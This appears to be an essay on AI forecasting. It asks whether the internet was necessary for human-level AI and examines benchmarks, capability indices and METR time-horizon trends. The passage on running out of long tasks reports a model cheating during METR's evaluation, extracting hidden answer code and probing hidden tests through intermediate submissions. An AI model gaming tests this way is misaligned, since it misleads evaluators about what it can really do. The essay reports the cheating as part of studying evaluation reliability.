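The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge made the idea of an intelligent network well known. Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993) lists several ways technology might produce greater-than-human intelligence, and one is that large computer networks and their users might "wake up". His example was Usenet, an early system of online discussion groups. Vinge thought the computer systems of the time would break down under their own complexity if Usenet's "group mind" didn't help the people who ran them.

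Vinge's notes for *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005) still include an internet that attains "unquestioned life and intelligence", alongside success in ordinary AI research. *Signs of the singularity* (Vinge, 2008) separates two versions of the idea. In the internet scenario, humanity and its networks, computers and databases together become effective enough to count as a superhuman being. In the "digital Gaia" scenario, the small processors embedded in everyday objects do so. A forecaster would look for the internet scenario in how well large online groups solve problems that no member could solve alone, and for digital Gaia in devices that manage more and more of the world without people.

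Neither of Vinge's lists makes a network a prerequisite, because both include routes that don't need one. The internet scenario wouldn't count as human-level AI under most definitions. HLMI, for example, requires machines that work without human help, and Usenet's intelligence came from its users. A network of machines alone could qualify, but connecting the machines wouldn't explain where they got their abilities.

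The internet has grown from millions of users to billions since 1993 without obviously becoming intelligent. Vinge (2010), in *The Technological Singularity*, stood by his original forecast that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

### The internet as the source of data

The strongest argument that a global communication network is necessary concerns training data. In a 2025 essay, the AI researcher Kevin Lu argued that the internet, not the transformer, made scaling possible. The transformer is the neural network design behind nearly all of today's language models, and scaling means improving a system by giving it more data and computation. In Lu's view, other designs could have learned much the same things from the same data, but only the internet could have supplied that data. People wrote online for their own reasons, so developers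 got the text almost free, and it covers subjects that nobody would have thought to commission writing about.

GPT-2 illustrates his point. When OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* announced the model in February 2019, GPT-2 could translate, summarise and answer questions at a rudimentary level, although OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next word on web pages.

Turning Lu's argument into a proof that the internet was necessary takes three premises:

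- A system that learns from people needs a vast and varied record of human activity to reach human level.
- Only a global network produces such a record.
- No route to human-level AI works without one.

Lu himself doesn't need the last premise, since he was explaining how scaling happened and not ruling out every alternative.

Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI* makes a similar argument about four advances, each of which gave researchers a new source of data: labelled images, web text, human ratings of a system's answers, and "verifiers" such as calculators and compilers, which can check an answer automatically. This supports Lu on the importance of data but weakens the case for the internet, because a calculator or compiler works just as well offline.

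*How did large language models get that way* gives the transformer more credit than Lu does. Predicting what comes next turns a single text into thousands of training examples, but the leading language models before 2017 had to read a text one word after another, which made it hard to divide the work among many chips. A transformer can process all the words of a training text at once. If that is right, Lu's contrast is misleading, because web text became so useful only once researchers had a design that could process it. How much credit each deserves is also a poor guide to whether web text was necessary. The clearest test of that is to see how well a transformer does without it.

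### How much data learning takes

In 1989, Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a small neural network, with fewer than 10,000 parameters, to read handwritten digits from postal codes. Training took three days and used 7,291 images. In 2022, AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the network to see what 33 years of progress had changed. The original images seem to be lost, so he used shrunken ones from a later, larger collection. He then tried modern training methods and more data, separately and together, without making the network bigger. Chameleon's *Reproducing "Deep Neural Nets: 33 years ago and 33 years from now"* (2023) adapts his work as a teaching exercise.

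| Training images | Errors with 1989 methods | Errors with modern methods |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7,291 | 82 | 32 |
| 50,000 | 54 | 24 |

On 2,007 test images, better methods removed 61% of the errors, while seven times as much data removed 34%. With modern methods in place, the extra data removed only eight more errors, which could be chance. Karpathy thought a time traveller to 1989 would soon have needed a bigger computer to make further progress.

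So data wasn't the main limit on this network's performance. But the task has only ten possible answers and requires no knowledge of the world. Researchers also developed the modern methods over decades of experimenting on ever larger collections of data, many from the web. Without those collections, they might not have found the methods.

The BabyLM Challenge tests how much language a system can learn from at most 100 million words, roughly what a child has heard by the early teens. Alex Warstadt and colleagues, who organised the first round in 2023, reported that the winning design outperformed models trained on trillions of words. The tests mostly covered grammar and understanding short passages, so a system can score well and still be far from able to do a job.

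People, however, learn to do jobs from surprisingly little text. Someone who reads for two hours a day at 250 words a minute reads about 330 million words in 30 years. GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. People also learn from their senses and from practice, and they start with whatever learning abilities the genome provides. Their example shows that human-level intelligence doesn't require a vast written record, but nobody knows how to build a machine that learns as they do, and current methods do seem to need a great deal of data.

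### Language models from before the internet

Telling a modern language model to behave as if its knowledge ended earlier doesn't reliably remove the later knowledge (*Time Machine Experiments*, 2026). Several teams have therefore trained models from scratch on old text. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained one with 13 billion parameters on 260 billion tokens of pre-1931 English from books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions (*Introducing talkie*, 2026).

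They also trained a "modern twin" on web pages, using the same design and amount of computation. The twin did better on average, but removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The two models scored about the same on language understanding and numeracy. For these skills at least, a token of old print seems to be worth nearly as much as a token from the web.

In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller model, TypewriterLM, on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. They compared it with talkie and two models trained on modern text, using multiple-choice tests on which guessing would score about 25%.

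| Model | Latest text | Parameters | Easier science questions | Harder science questions | Completing a passage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 43% | 28% | 36% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 56% | 36% | 50% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.55 billion | 51% | 28% | 49% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77% | 52% | 66% |

Trained without the web, talkie slightly outperforms the largest version of GPT-2, but talkie has eight times as many parameters. Qwen3-4B is far ahead of both. It was trained on about 36 trillion tokens, nearly 140 times as many as talkie, and the questions are in modern English, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the amount of text from the effect of its age. Talkie's modern twin is a better test of what kind of text is needed, because it was trained with the same amount of computation as talkie.

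Levine and colleagues tested old-text models on programming by showing them examples in Python and giving them 100 attempts at each new problem. The models solved far fewer problems than web-trained ones, and all their correct answers were one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In one case, given a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places forward, talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

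We can learn little about the internet from this result, however. Text from before 1931 contains no programs because there were no digital computers. A world with computers but no internet would have programming manuals, magazines full of code and the files of every software company. In this respect, talkie's performance understates what would be possible in such a world.

In other respects, talkie overstates what a world without the web could achieve. Some later text got past the filters, so talkie can describe Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and parts of the Second World War. The leak is probably small. When Luo and colleagues tested several models on 2,344 historical events, those trained on old text assigned lower probabilities to events after their cutoff dates, while a modern model's probabilities changed little. A bigger problem is that when Levine and colleagues trained talkie to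 hold a conversation, they used Claude, a modern AI model that would not exist without the web, to judge its answers.

The researchers also got the old books through the internet. Levine and colleagues relied on digital collections such as the Internet Archive, and nearly 98% of TypewriterLM's text came from scanned books in Harvard's library. But they used the internet only to deliver the text. At about four bytes a token, talkie's whole training text comes to slightly more than one terabyte, so someone could have sent it by post on a two-terabyte hard disk.

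Scanning also introduces errors into old texts. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on raw scans learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. If 70% efficiency means a developer needs 1.4 times as much computation, 3.6-fold annual growth in training compute would make up the difference in about three months.

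### How far print could go

Even if print is as good as web text, there may not be enough of it. Two rules of thumb show how much computation a given amount of text can support. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found in 2022 that a fixed budget of computation goes furthest with about 20 tokens per parameter, which is exactly talkie's ratio. If *D* is the number of tokens, the number of parameters is *D*/20, and

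training FLOP = 6 × (*D*/20) × *D* = 0.3 × *D*²

A hundred times as much text can therefore support 10,000 times as much computation. Developers can also reuse text. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that training on the same text up to four times is almost as good as training on new text, so reuse can raise the limit on computation about 16-fold.

Levine and colleagues expect to find well over a trillion tokens of historical text. Google counted about 130 million printed book titles in 2010. At roughly 100,000 words each, they would contain 13 trillion words, or about 17 trillion tokens. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that all public text written by people comes to about 300 trillion tokens, after adjusting for quality and repetition.

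| Text | Tokens | FLOP supported by one pass | FLOP supported by four passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| talkie's training text | 260 billion | 2 × 10²² | 3 × 10²³ |
| Historical English text | 1 trillion | 3 × 10²³ | 5 × 10²⁴ |
| All printed books | 17 trillion | 9 × 10²⁵ | 1.4 × 10²⁷ |
| All public text | 300 trillion | 3 × 10²⁸ | 4 × 10²⁹ |

By this estimate, a trillion tokens would support about as much computation as GPT-3 used. Levine and colleagues are somewhat more hopeful and expect a model similar to the original ChatGPT. All printed books together would support a run of around 10²⁷ FLOP, the size assumed in earlier examples for the largest runs so far. Those books are in many languages, and most languages have far less text than English. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), for example, a collection of Polish text from before 1918, has only 3.1 billion words.

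People could also make a new record without a network. If a million volunteers carried recorders and each spoke for two hours a day at 2.5 words a second, they would record 6.6 trillion words a year. In two years they would match the word count of all printed books combined. Much of it would be repetitive small talk, and little of it would explain anything as carefully as a textbook. Still, a global network is not the only way to produce a vast record of human activity, although the internet produced one cheaply and without anyone having to plan it.

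### Routes that use less human data

Some systems have become superhuman at a task without any human examples. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself. After three days, it won all 100 games against the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so the program could generate perfectly scored practice games indefinitely. Mathematics and programming partly share this advantage, since a computer can check many of the answers, but tasks such as managing a company or comforting a patient don't.

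Synthetic data, which AI systems generate for training other systems, usually still depends on human text, because the systems that generate it usually learned from the web. Levine and colleagues observe that nearly all modern language models depend on the web, either directly or through such data. Learning from verifiers has mostly depended on the web too, because developers start from a model already trained on it.

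Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* reports on researchers who favour other routes. Some want systems to build internal models of how the world works, and others want to rely purely on reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error. None of these routes has yet produced a system as general as today's language models. This is weak evidence for Lu's side, because developers had little reason to spend much on the alternatives while easily available web text kept giving results.

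The internet isn't strictly necessary for reaching human-level intelligence, because human beings became intelligent without any network. Repeating evolution is therefore another possible route, though it could be useless in practice because it might take 10⁴¹ FLOP or more.

### Today's chips without the internet

In a world with today's chips, telephones and aeroplanes but no internet, developers could still build local networks linking thousands of chips inside a data centre, as training a large model requires.

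They would first need data. Scanning 130 million books at an assumed $30 each would cost about $4 billion, less than 1% of what the four largest American cloud companies planned to invest in 2026. Time would be a greater problem. Google took about 15 years to scan 40 million books, so scanning all 130 million in ten years would mean working about five times as fast. Publishers would also have to agree, and they might want much more money than the scanning would cost.

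Without the internet, researchers could still share ideas by post, by telephone and at conferences, as LeCun's generation largely did. Galanos (2023), in *To Have Done with The Metaphor of Summers and Winters*, argues that AI and the internet developed together and that each was crucial to the other at several points, starting with the role of networking in DARPA's Strategic Computing initiative, a military research programme. But the internet may only have made AI progress faster. If ten advances had to build on one another, and each took six months longer to reach the people who made the next, the delays would add up to five years. Chip companies would also have to exchange designs and orders by courier or over private lines, which would be expensive but possible.

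Getting AI systems to users without a global network would be fairly easy. At 16 bits per parameter, a model the size of talkie takes up 26 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. Larger models could run on machines in offices, or in data centres that customers reached by telephone. Developers could pay people to rate answers and could collect records from customers on disks. They might not need many examples to teach a model to follow instructions. Luo and colleagues used 1,000 examples for one version of TypewriterLM, although a modern AI model wrote the questions.

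Without a global network, AI developers couldn't easily replace the money it brings in. ChatGPT could spread so quickly because its users were already online. Sales by disk and telephone would grow far more slowly, and most of the companies that now pay for the largest data centres wouldn't exist in anything like their present form. The thought experiment understates this loss because it assumes today's chips, and demand from internet companies helped pay for their development.

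| Role | Replacement | Rough delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source of data | scanned books, recorded speech, company files | 5 to 10 years |
| Coordination | post, telephone, conferences, private lines | about 5 years |
| Reaching users | disks, office machines, telephone connections | 5 years or more, mainly through lost revenue |
| Medium of intelligence | ordinary data centres | none |

These delays are guesses, and they would partly overlap, since scanning could continue while researchers waited for one another's papers. A total delay of 10 to 20 years seems reasonable, though it could be much longer without the assumption about chips.

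Human-level AI would almost certainly be possible without a global communication network. But without one, systems as capable as today's probably wouldn't have existed by 2026. If human-level AI arrives in the next decade or so, the network will probably have been necessary for it to arrive that soon.

### What this changes in a forecast

The internet already exists, so a forecast that multiplies the probabilities of necessary conditions would give this one 100%, which doesn't change the result. The condition can still affect how much early failures to build human-level AI count. But with a first-trial probability of 1/300, excluding every failure before 1995 added only 0.3 percentage points to the ten-year forecast, which most forecasters can safely ignore.

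The premises behind Lu's argument matter more for the future, because developers are running out of new text. The 300 trillion tokens of public text would support about 1.4 orders of magnitude more training compute than 10²⁷ FLOP if models train on each token once, and 2.6 if they train on each token four times. If training compute grows 3.6-fold a year, developers would reach those limits in about 2.6 and 4.7 years. The Epoch AI researchers similarly expected developers to use up the stock between 2026 and 2032. They put the stock at between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion tokens, so the corresponding compute limits differ by a factor of 100.

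The log-uniform example spread the remaining probability over the 14 orders of magnitude between 10²⁷ and 10⁴¹ FLOP. Public text is enough for at most 2.6 of those, which hold about 19% of that probability. A forecaster who believes that every route needs more and more human data should doubt that computation alone will be enough for the rest, and should ask where the additional data will come from. A forecaster who expects systems to learn mainly from verifiers, simulations or their own experience can keep the original distribution.

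Most forecasters should take a position somewhere between the two. More efficient algorithms would learn more from the same text, and developers can also train on video, private documents and records of people at work. The network now carries far more of that material than it did when OpenAI trained GPT-2 on web pages, but much of it belongs to companies and people who haven't agreed to share it.

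## Benchmarks, capability indices and time horizons as proxies

Forecasts built on computation, data and past failures leave out what AI systems can already do. Davidson's method, for example, counts a year of rapid improvement as one more failure. To use that improvement as evidence, a forecaster needs a proxy, something measurable now that should rise as human-level AI gets closer.

Forecasters who use a proxy measure it, extrapolate it, and assume a threshold at which human-level AI will have arrived. Suppose the best system scores 40% on an exam, the best score rises by 15 percentage points a year, and the forecaster thinks a human-level system would score 85%. The forecast is then that human-level AI will arrive in three years. If the 40% is off by five points, the date moves by four months, and if the right threshold is 100%, the date is a year later.

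### Tests that fill up

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing AI systems. It saturates when the best systems get nearly everything right, so it can no longer distinguish between them. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, and that test questions have leaked into training data.

Epoch AI released FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025, when the best score was about 5%. Fourteen months later, in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

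The two scores come from slightly different tests, because in June 2026 Epoch AI replaced the 50 problems of Tier 4 with a corrected set of 43 after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Even if 42% of the original problems had been impossible to answer, a perfect system would have scored 58%, so most of the rise is real.

Anyone who had chosen Tier 4 as the threshold would now have to say that human-level AI is here. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, came close to that view at Astra's launch when he suggested that people might one day look back on the model as the moment AGI was created, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Many others disagree, and the score can't show who is right, because AI could be far better than people at mathematics for years and still be worse at most office jobs.

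A score also depends on how the tester runs the test. ARC-AGI-3 puts a system into unfamiliar puzzle environments and measures how efficiently it learns to solve them. The system runs inside a harness, software that passes it the state of the puzzle and carries out its moves. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, uses a standard harness for every developer. Astra scored 62.7% with that harness and 99.9% with one that included features designed by OpenAI.

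The higher score is a better guide to what Astra can do with good support, and the lower one is better for comparing it with its rivals. If a forecaster had set a threshold of 90%, Astra would have passed on the higher score and failed on the lower one on the same day. Live Science reports that the foundation doesn't accept even the higher score as proof of AGI, because its puzzles are closed and predictable in ways that the real world isn't.

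### Putting many tests on one scale

When AI systems score near the maximum on a test, researchers write a harder one, which interrupts the trend line. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects. After systems saturated it, its lead author, Dan Hendrycks, helped write a successor, Humanity's Last Exam. The best score on the new exam was 13.4% at its release in early 2025 and later reached 44.7%. The successor is harder, but the scores alone don't show by how much, so forecasters can't combine the two exams' scores into a single trend.

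Epoch AI's Capabilities Index joins such tests together. It assumes that each model has a single level of capability, *C*, and each test a single level of difficulty, *D*. The expected score is

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

where α describes how sharply the test separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should get half the marks. Epoch AI fits all the capabilities and difficulties together, using the scores of many models on many tests. Models that took both an old test and a new one show how much harder the new one is.

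In this illustration, α is 0.1 for both tests:

| Capability of the model | Score on a test of difficulty 130 | Score on a test of difficulty 150 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 140 | 73% | 27% |
| 150 | 88% | 50% |
| 160 | 95% | 73% |

The last ten points of capability add 23 percentage points to the score on the harder test but only seven on the easier one, where scores are already near the maximum. The index rises by the same amount at each step.

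On Epoch AI's capability index, GPT-4 (March 2023) scores about 126 points, GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150, and GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) scores 167. The best score has recently risen by about 15 points a year. Anthropic computes a version of the index for its own models, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on this version have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before.

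The index makes extrapolation easier but provides no threshold for human-level AI, which could be at 180 or at 300. Adding 100 points to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predicted scores unchanged, so an index value of 167 is meaningful only relative to other models and tests. A single number also hides uneven progress. A system that improved only at mathematics and programming would rise on the index if enough of the tests covered them.

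Hendrycks and colleagues' measure does have an endpoint. It gives up to ten points in each of ten domains, and a system that scores 100 counts as AGI, which they define as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. GPT-4 scored 27, and GPT-5, released 29 months later, scored 57. At that pace, a system would reach 100 in early 2029.

The breakdown by domain makes that date hard to believe. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, so it cannot gain more points there. It scored no higher than GPT-4 in three domains (storing new long-term memories, retrieving them accurately, and speed), which account for 23 of the 43 missing points. A total near the top can also mislead, since a system that could not remember one day's work the next would still score 90 if it had full marks everywhere else.

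### How METR computes a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, orders tasks by how long they take a skilled person, which gives people at least a way to picture how far AI is from human level. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured in human time, that the model completes half the time.

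METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. Then it runs the model on each task six times. Finally it fits a logistic curve to the results, using the logarithm of the human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. The curve is equivalent to

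chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *t* is the human time, *h* is the 50% horizon and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is two hours and β is 1, the model succeeds at 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is therefore half an hour. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, had a 50% horizon of about an hour and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes, which fits a β of 1.

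A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. AI systems are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and the people who were timed came to them without background, like new hires or freelancers, so a model with a two-hour horizon can't necessarily do whatever an employee does in two hours. Independent problems also don't add up to a longer task. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them up.

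### How fast the horizon is growing

In January 2026 METR (2026) published new estimates from a larger set of 228 tasks:

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
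| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |

In March 2026, METR corrected an error in its curve fitting, which lowered its recent time-horizon estimates by up to 20%. With the corrected fit, the estimates were about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

Everyone agrees that the growth is roughly exponential, but the doubling time depends on where the line starts:

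| Basis | Doubling time | Growth per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models since 2019 | 196 days (about 7 months) | 3.6-fold |
| Models since 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold |
| Models since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| METR's update of November 2026 | about 3.6 months | 10-fold |

The first three rows come from METR's January release. The last comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relies on a report by The Information. The longest series has the most data, but if progress sped up around 2024, its average is out of date. The shortest series rests on few models and is sensitive to the choice of tasks. With METR's older set of 170 tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days instead of 89.

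Changing the tasks also changed the time horizons measured for the same models. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, while the horizon of one GPT-4 version fell by 57%.

The human completion times are another weak point, since METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for errors in these times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

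A forecaster can tolerate a constant error of a factor of 2.3, which is 1.2 doublings, or about five months if the horizon doubles every four months. An error that grows with task length would be worse because it would distort the trend. ErnestScribbler describes a possible error of this kind that the public data can't rule out. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, those tasks look shorter than they should, and the true horizon has been growing faster than the chart shows.

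### Running out of long tasks

The time horizon can saturate like any other test, even though its scale has no upper limit. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the January set of tasks. Estimating the task length at which a model succeeds half the time requires tasks on both sides of that length. When a model completes nearly every task, there are too few failures to locate it precisely, and small changes in the data move the estimate a long way.

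Cheating can make these measurements even less reliable. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that June, it detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same basic harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it used intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests METR would use to judge its final submission.

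The model's 50% horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours, or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated attempts in which the model cheated. Counting them as failures lowers the estimate, and counting them as successes raises it. Neither is obviously right, since a model that cheats might have been able to do the task honestly. The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, which is about a year and a half of progress if the horizon doubles every four months.

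In November 2026, METR released new results on much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Faisal, the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now complete tasks that take a person about a work week.

The update also covers work that calls for judgement, on which the models did worse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR also asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Yet the same article reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on this task, up from clearly below it a year earlier. Perhaps a design can meet METR's minimum standard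 without being useful. A proxy made only of tasks with checkable answers would not have shown the difference between this kind of work and programming.

### Why longer tasks are harder

METR's curve shows how success falls as tasks get longer but not why, and the reason affects how far forecasters should extrapolate it. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in 2025 that a long task is a chain of short steps, each with the same small chance of a mistake that ruins the whole task. The chance of completing a task of length *t* is then 2^(−*t*/*h*), where *h* is the length at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a 50% chance of completing a two-hour task would have a 25% chance at four hours and a 12.5% chance at six.

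Models may also fail more often at longer tasks because a longer task is more likely to contain one very hard step. Suppose the difficulty of each step is a random number, and a task is as hard as the largest of its *n* numbers. Suppose the model can handle anything up to the largest of *m* such numbers. All *m* + *n* numbers are equally likely to be the largest, so the model succeeds with probability *m* ÷ (*m* + *n*). If *n* is proportional to the length of the task, this is METR's curve with a β of 1.

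| Length of task | Many steps that can each fail | One hardest step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a tenth of the horizon | 93% | 91% |
| the horizon | 50% | 50% |
| twice the horizon | 25% | 33% |
| ten times the horizon | 0.1% | 9% |

The two explanations are hard to tell apart on tasks near the horizon, but they have very different implications for much longer tasks. If mistakes at each step are the problem, halving their rate doubles the horizon, and a model that learns to notice and fix its own mistakes could soon handle very long tasks. If the hardest step is the problem, being more careful won't help, because the model lacks an ability that the step requires.

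According to METR, when GPT-5 repeatedly attempted tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every task of a given length carried the same risk of a slip, six runs at a 50% chance would all end the same way on only about one task in 32, rather than on two thirds of them. Whether GPT-5 succeeds evidently depends mostly on the task, which is some evidence for the hardest-step explanation. However, a chain of steps could produce the same pattern if the steps of some tasks are much riskier than those of others.

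### From test tasks to ordinary work

METR's first paper found that models do worse on messier tasks, meaning those that look more like real work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that no model succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half of the tasks that take a minute or longer. It argues that METR should have treated this as its main result.

Companies have since begun to publish how well AI does on their own researchers' tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Putting METR's type of curve through each pair of figures gives a rough horizon for real work:

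| Month in 2026 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |

On these numbers, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to METR's trend, while the 80% horizon hardly moved. The 80% estimate is less reliable because both measured success rates are far from 80%. But Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, also gets an 80% horizon of 16 minutes for OpenAI, after adjusting for impossible tasks and faulty tools, and about nine minutes for Google. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon has been growing much more slowly than in forecasts based on METR's chart.

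Naam concludes that the charts are badly misleading about real work. But part of the 18-fold gap between 40 hours and 2.2 hours arises because METR's times are for people new to a project. He acknowledges that an expert in the area might be up to ten times as fast, so a 40-hour work week on METR's scale could be four hours for the researcher whose task it is. Measured in doublings, that would account for more than half of the gap. The rest probably reflects vague instructions, large codebases and results that can't be checked automatically. Researchers may also hand over harder tasks as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress.

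### Three thresholds and two doubling times

Suppose the 50% time horizon was 40 hours in September 2026, when OpenAI released Astra. A work year has about 2,000 hours, so a month of work is about 167 hours and three years of work is about 6,000. The number of doublings needed to reach a threshold is log₂(threshold / 40 hours).

| Threshold | Doublings needed | Date if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months | Date if it doubles every 7 months |
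| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One month of work | 2.1 | April 2027 | November 2027 |
| One year | 5.6 | May 2028 | December 2029 |
| Three years | 7.2 | November 2028 | November 2030 |

The six forecasts all start from the same measurement but range from April 2027 to November 2030. Raising the threshold from a month to three years adds 19 months at the faster rate and three years at the slower one. If the threshold refers to ordinary work instead of test tasks, closing an 18-fold gap takes another 4.2 doublings, which adds 15 months at the faster rate and 29 months at the slower one.

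More data will help settle the doubling time, but not the threshold for human-level AI. One argument for a low threshold is that managers already divide year-long projects into tasks of a week or a month. If AI can do those tasks and also divide up the work, a time horizon of a month may be enough. The argument for a high threshold is that some work can't be divided. Someone who has spent two years on a system knows why earlier attempts failed, and a series of newcomers with good notes might not be able to replace that person.

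### The AI Futures Project's model

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) used this method for the scenario *AI 2027*. Its milestone was a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at an AGI company does, 30 times as fast and much more cheaply. The forecast started from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025 and a doubling time of 4.5 months.

The two forecasters disagreed about the threshold. Nikola Jurkovic's median was 1.5 months of work, and Eli Lifland's was ten years, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years. Lifland thought six months would be enough on real tasks, timed by how long the best people take, and multiplied by 20 to allow for the difference between those tasks and METR's. The 18-fold gap at OpenAI suggests this multiplier was about right, at least for now.

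They also disagreed with the assumption that every doubling takes equally long. Lifland gave 45% to the possibility that each takes 10% less time than the one before, and 10% to the possibility that each takes 10% more. This makes a large difference, as the time from March 2025 to each threshold shows:

| Pattern | To 1.5 months of work | To 10 years of work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time | 2.4 years | 3.1 years |
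| Every doubling takes 4.5 months | 3.7 years | 6.1 years |
| Each doubling takes 10% more time | 5.9 years | 14 years |

In the first row, the disagreement about the threshold hardly matters because the later doublings take so little time. The whole infinite series would finish in 45 months, by the end of 2028. One argument for this pattern is that a person who can manage a one-month project needs little extra skill to manage a two-month one. Another is that a system better than people at everything should be able to finish any project that people can.

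The second argument is weaker than it looks, because METR measures whether a model succeeds, not whether it does better than a person. Even a superhuman system could fail at half of all ten-year tasks. The measurements also don't favour unlimited acceleration, since METR found that an exponential curve fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbolic one, which would reach infinity at a finite date. The faster growth since 2024 could be a change from one steady rate to another.

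The second method started from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and shows how long after saturation the milestone could come. A logistic curve predicted that AI would saturate RE-Bench in 2026. The forecasters then listed what a system might still lack, such as the ability to handle large codebases or to work without ready-made tests, and estimated how long each gap would take to close at the 2024 rate of progress. Jurkovic's medians add up to 33 months, Lifland's to 43, and those of the forecasting company FutureSearch to 75.

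The forecast was also unstable. An error in the code overstated how much AI would speed up research along the way, and correcting it moved the median by about nine months. After a month of feedback, Lifland's median from the time horizon method moved from 2027 to 2029.

The *AI Futures Model*, which replaced this forecast in December 2025, still extends METR's trend to a required horizon, now the one needed for an automated coder. It makes the horizon depend on effective compute instead of the date, so the horizon doubles more slowly if investment slows and faster as AI takes over more of the coding.

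In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one year. Reaching the lower threshold takes about 1.6 fewer doublings (log₂ 3). With the doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months that the project was using, this moves the date about six or seven months earlier. With a doubling time of seven months, it would move the date eleven months earlier. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, starting from the 2025 figures, the same change moves the date less than two months earlier.

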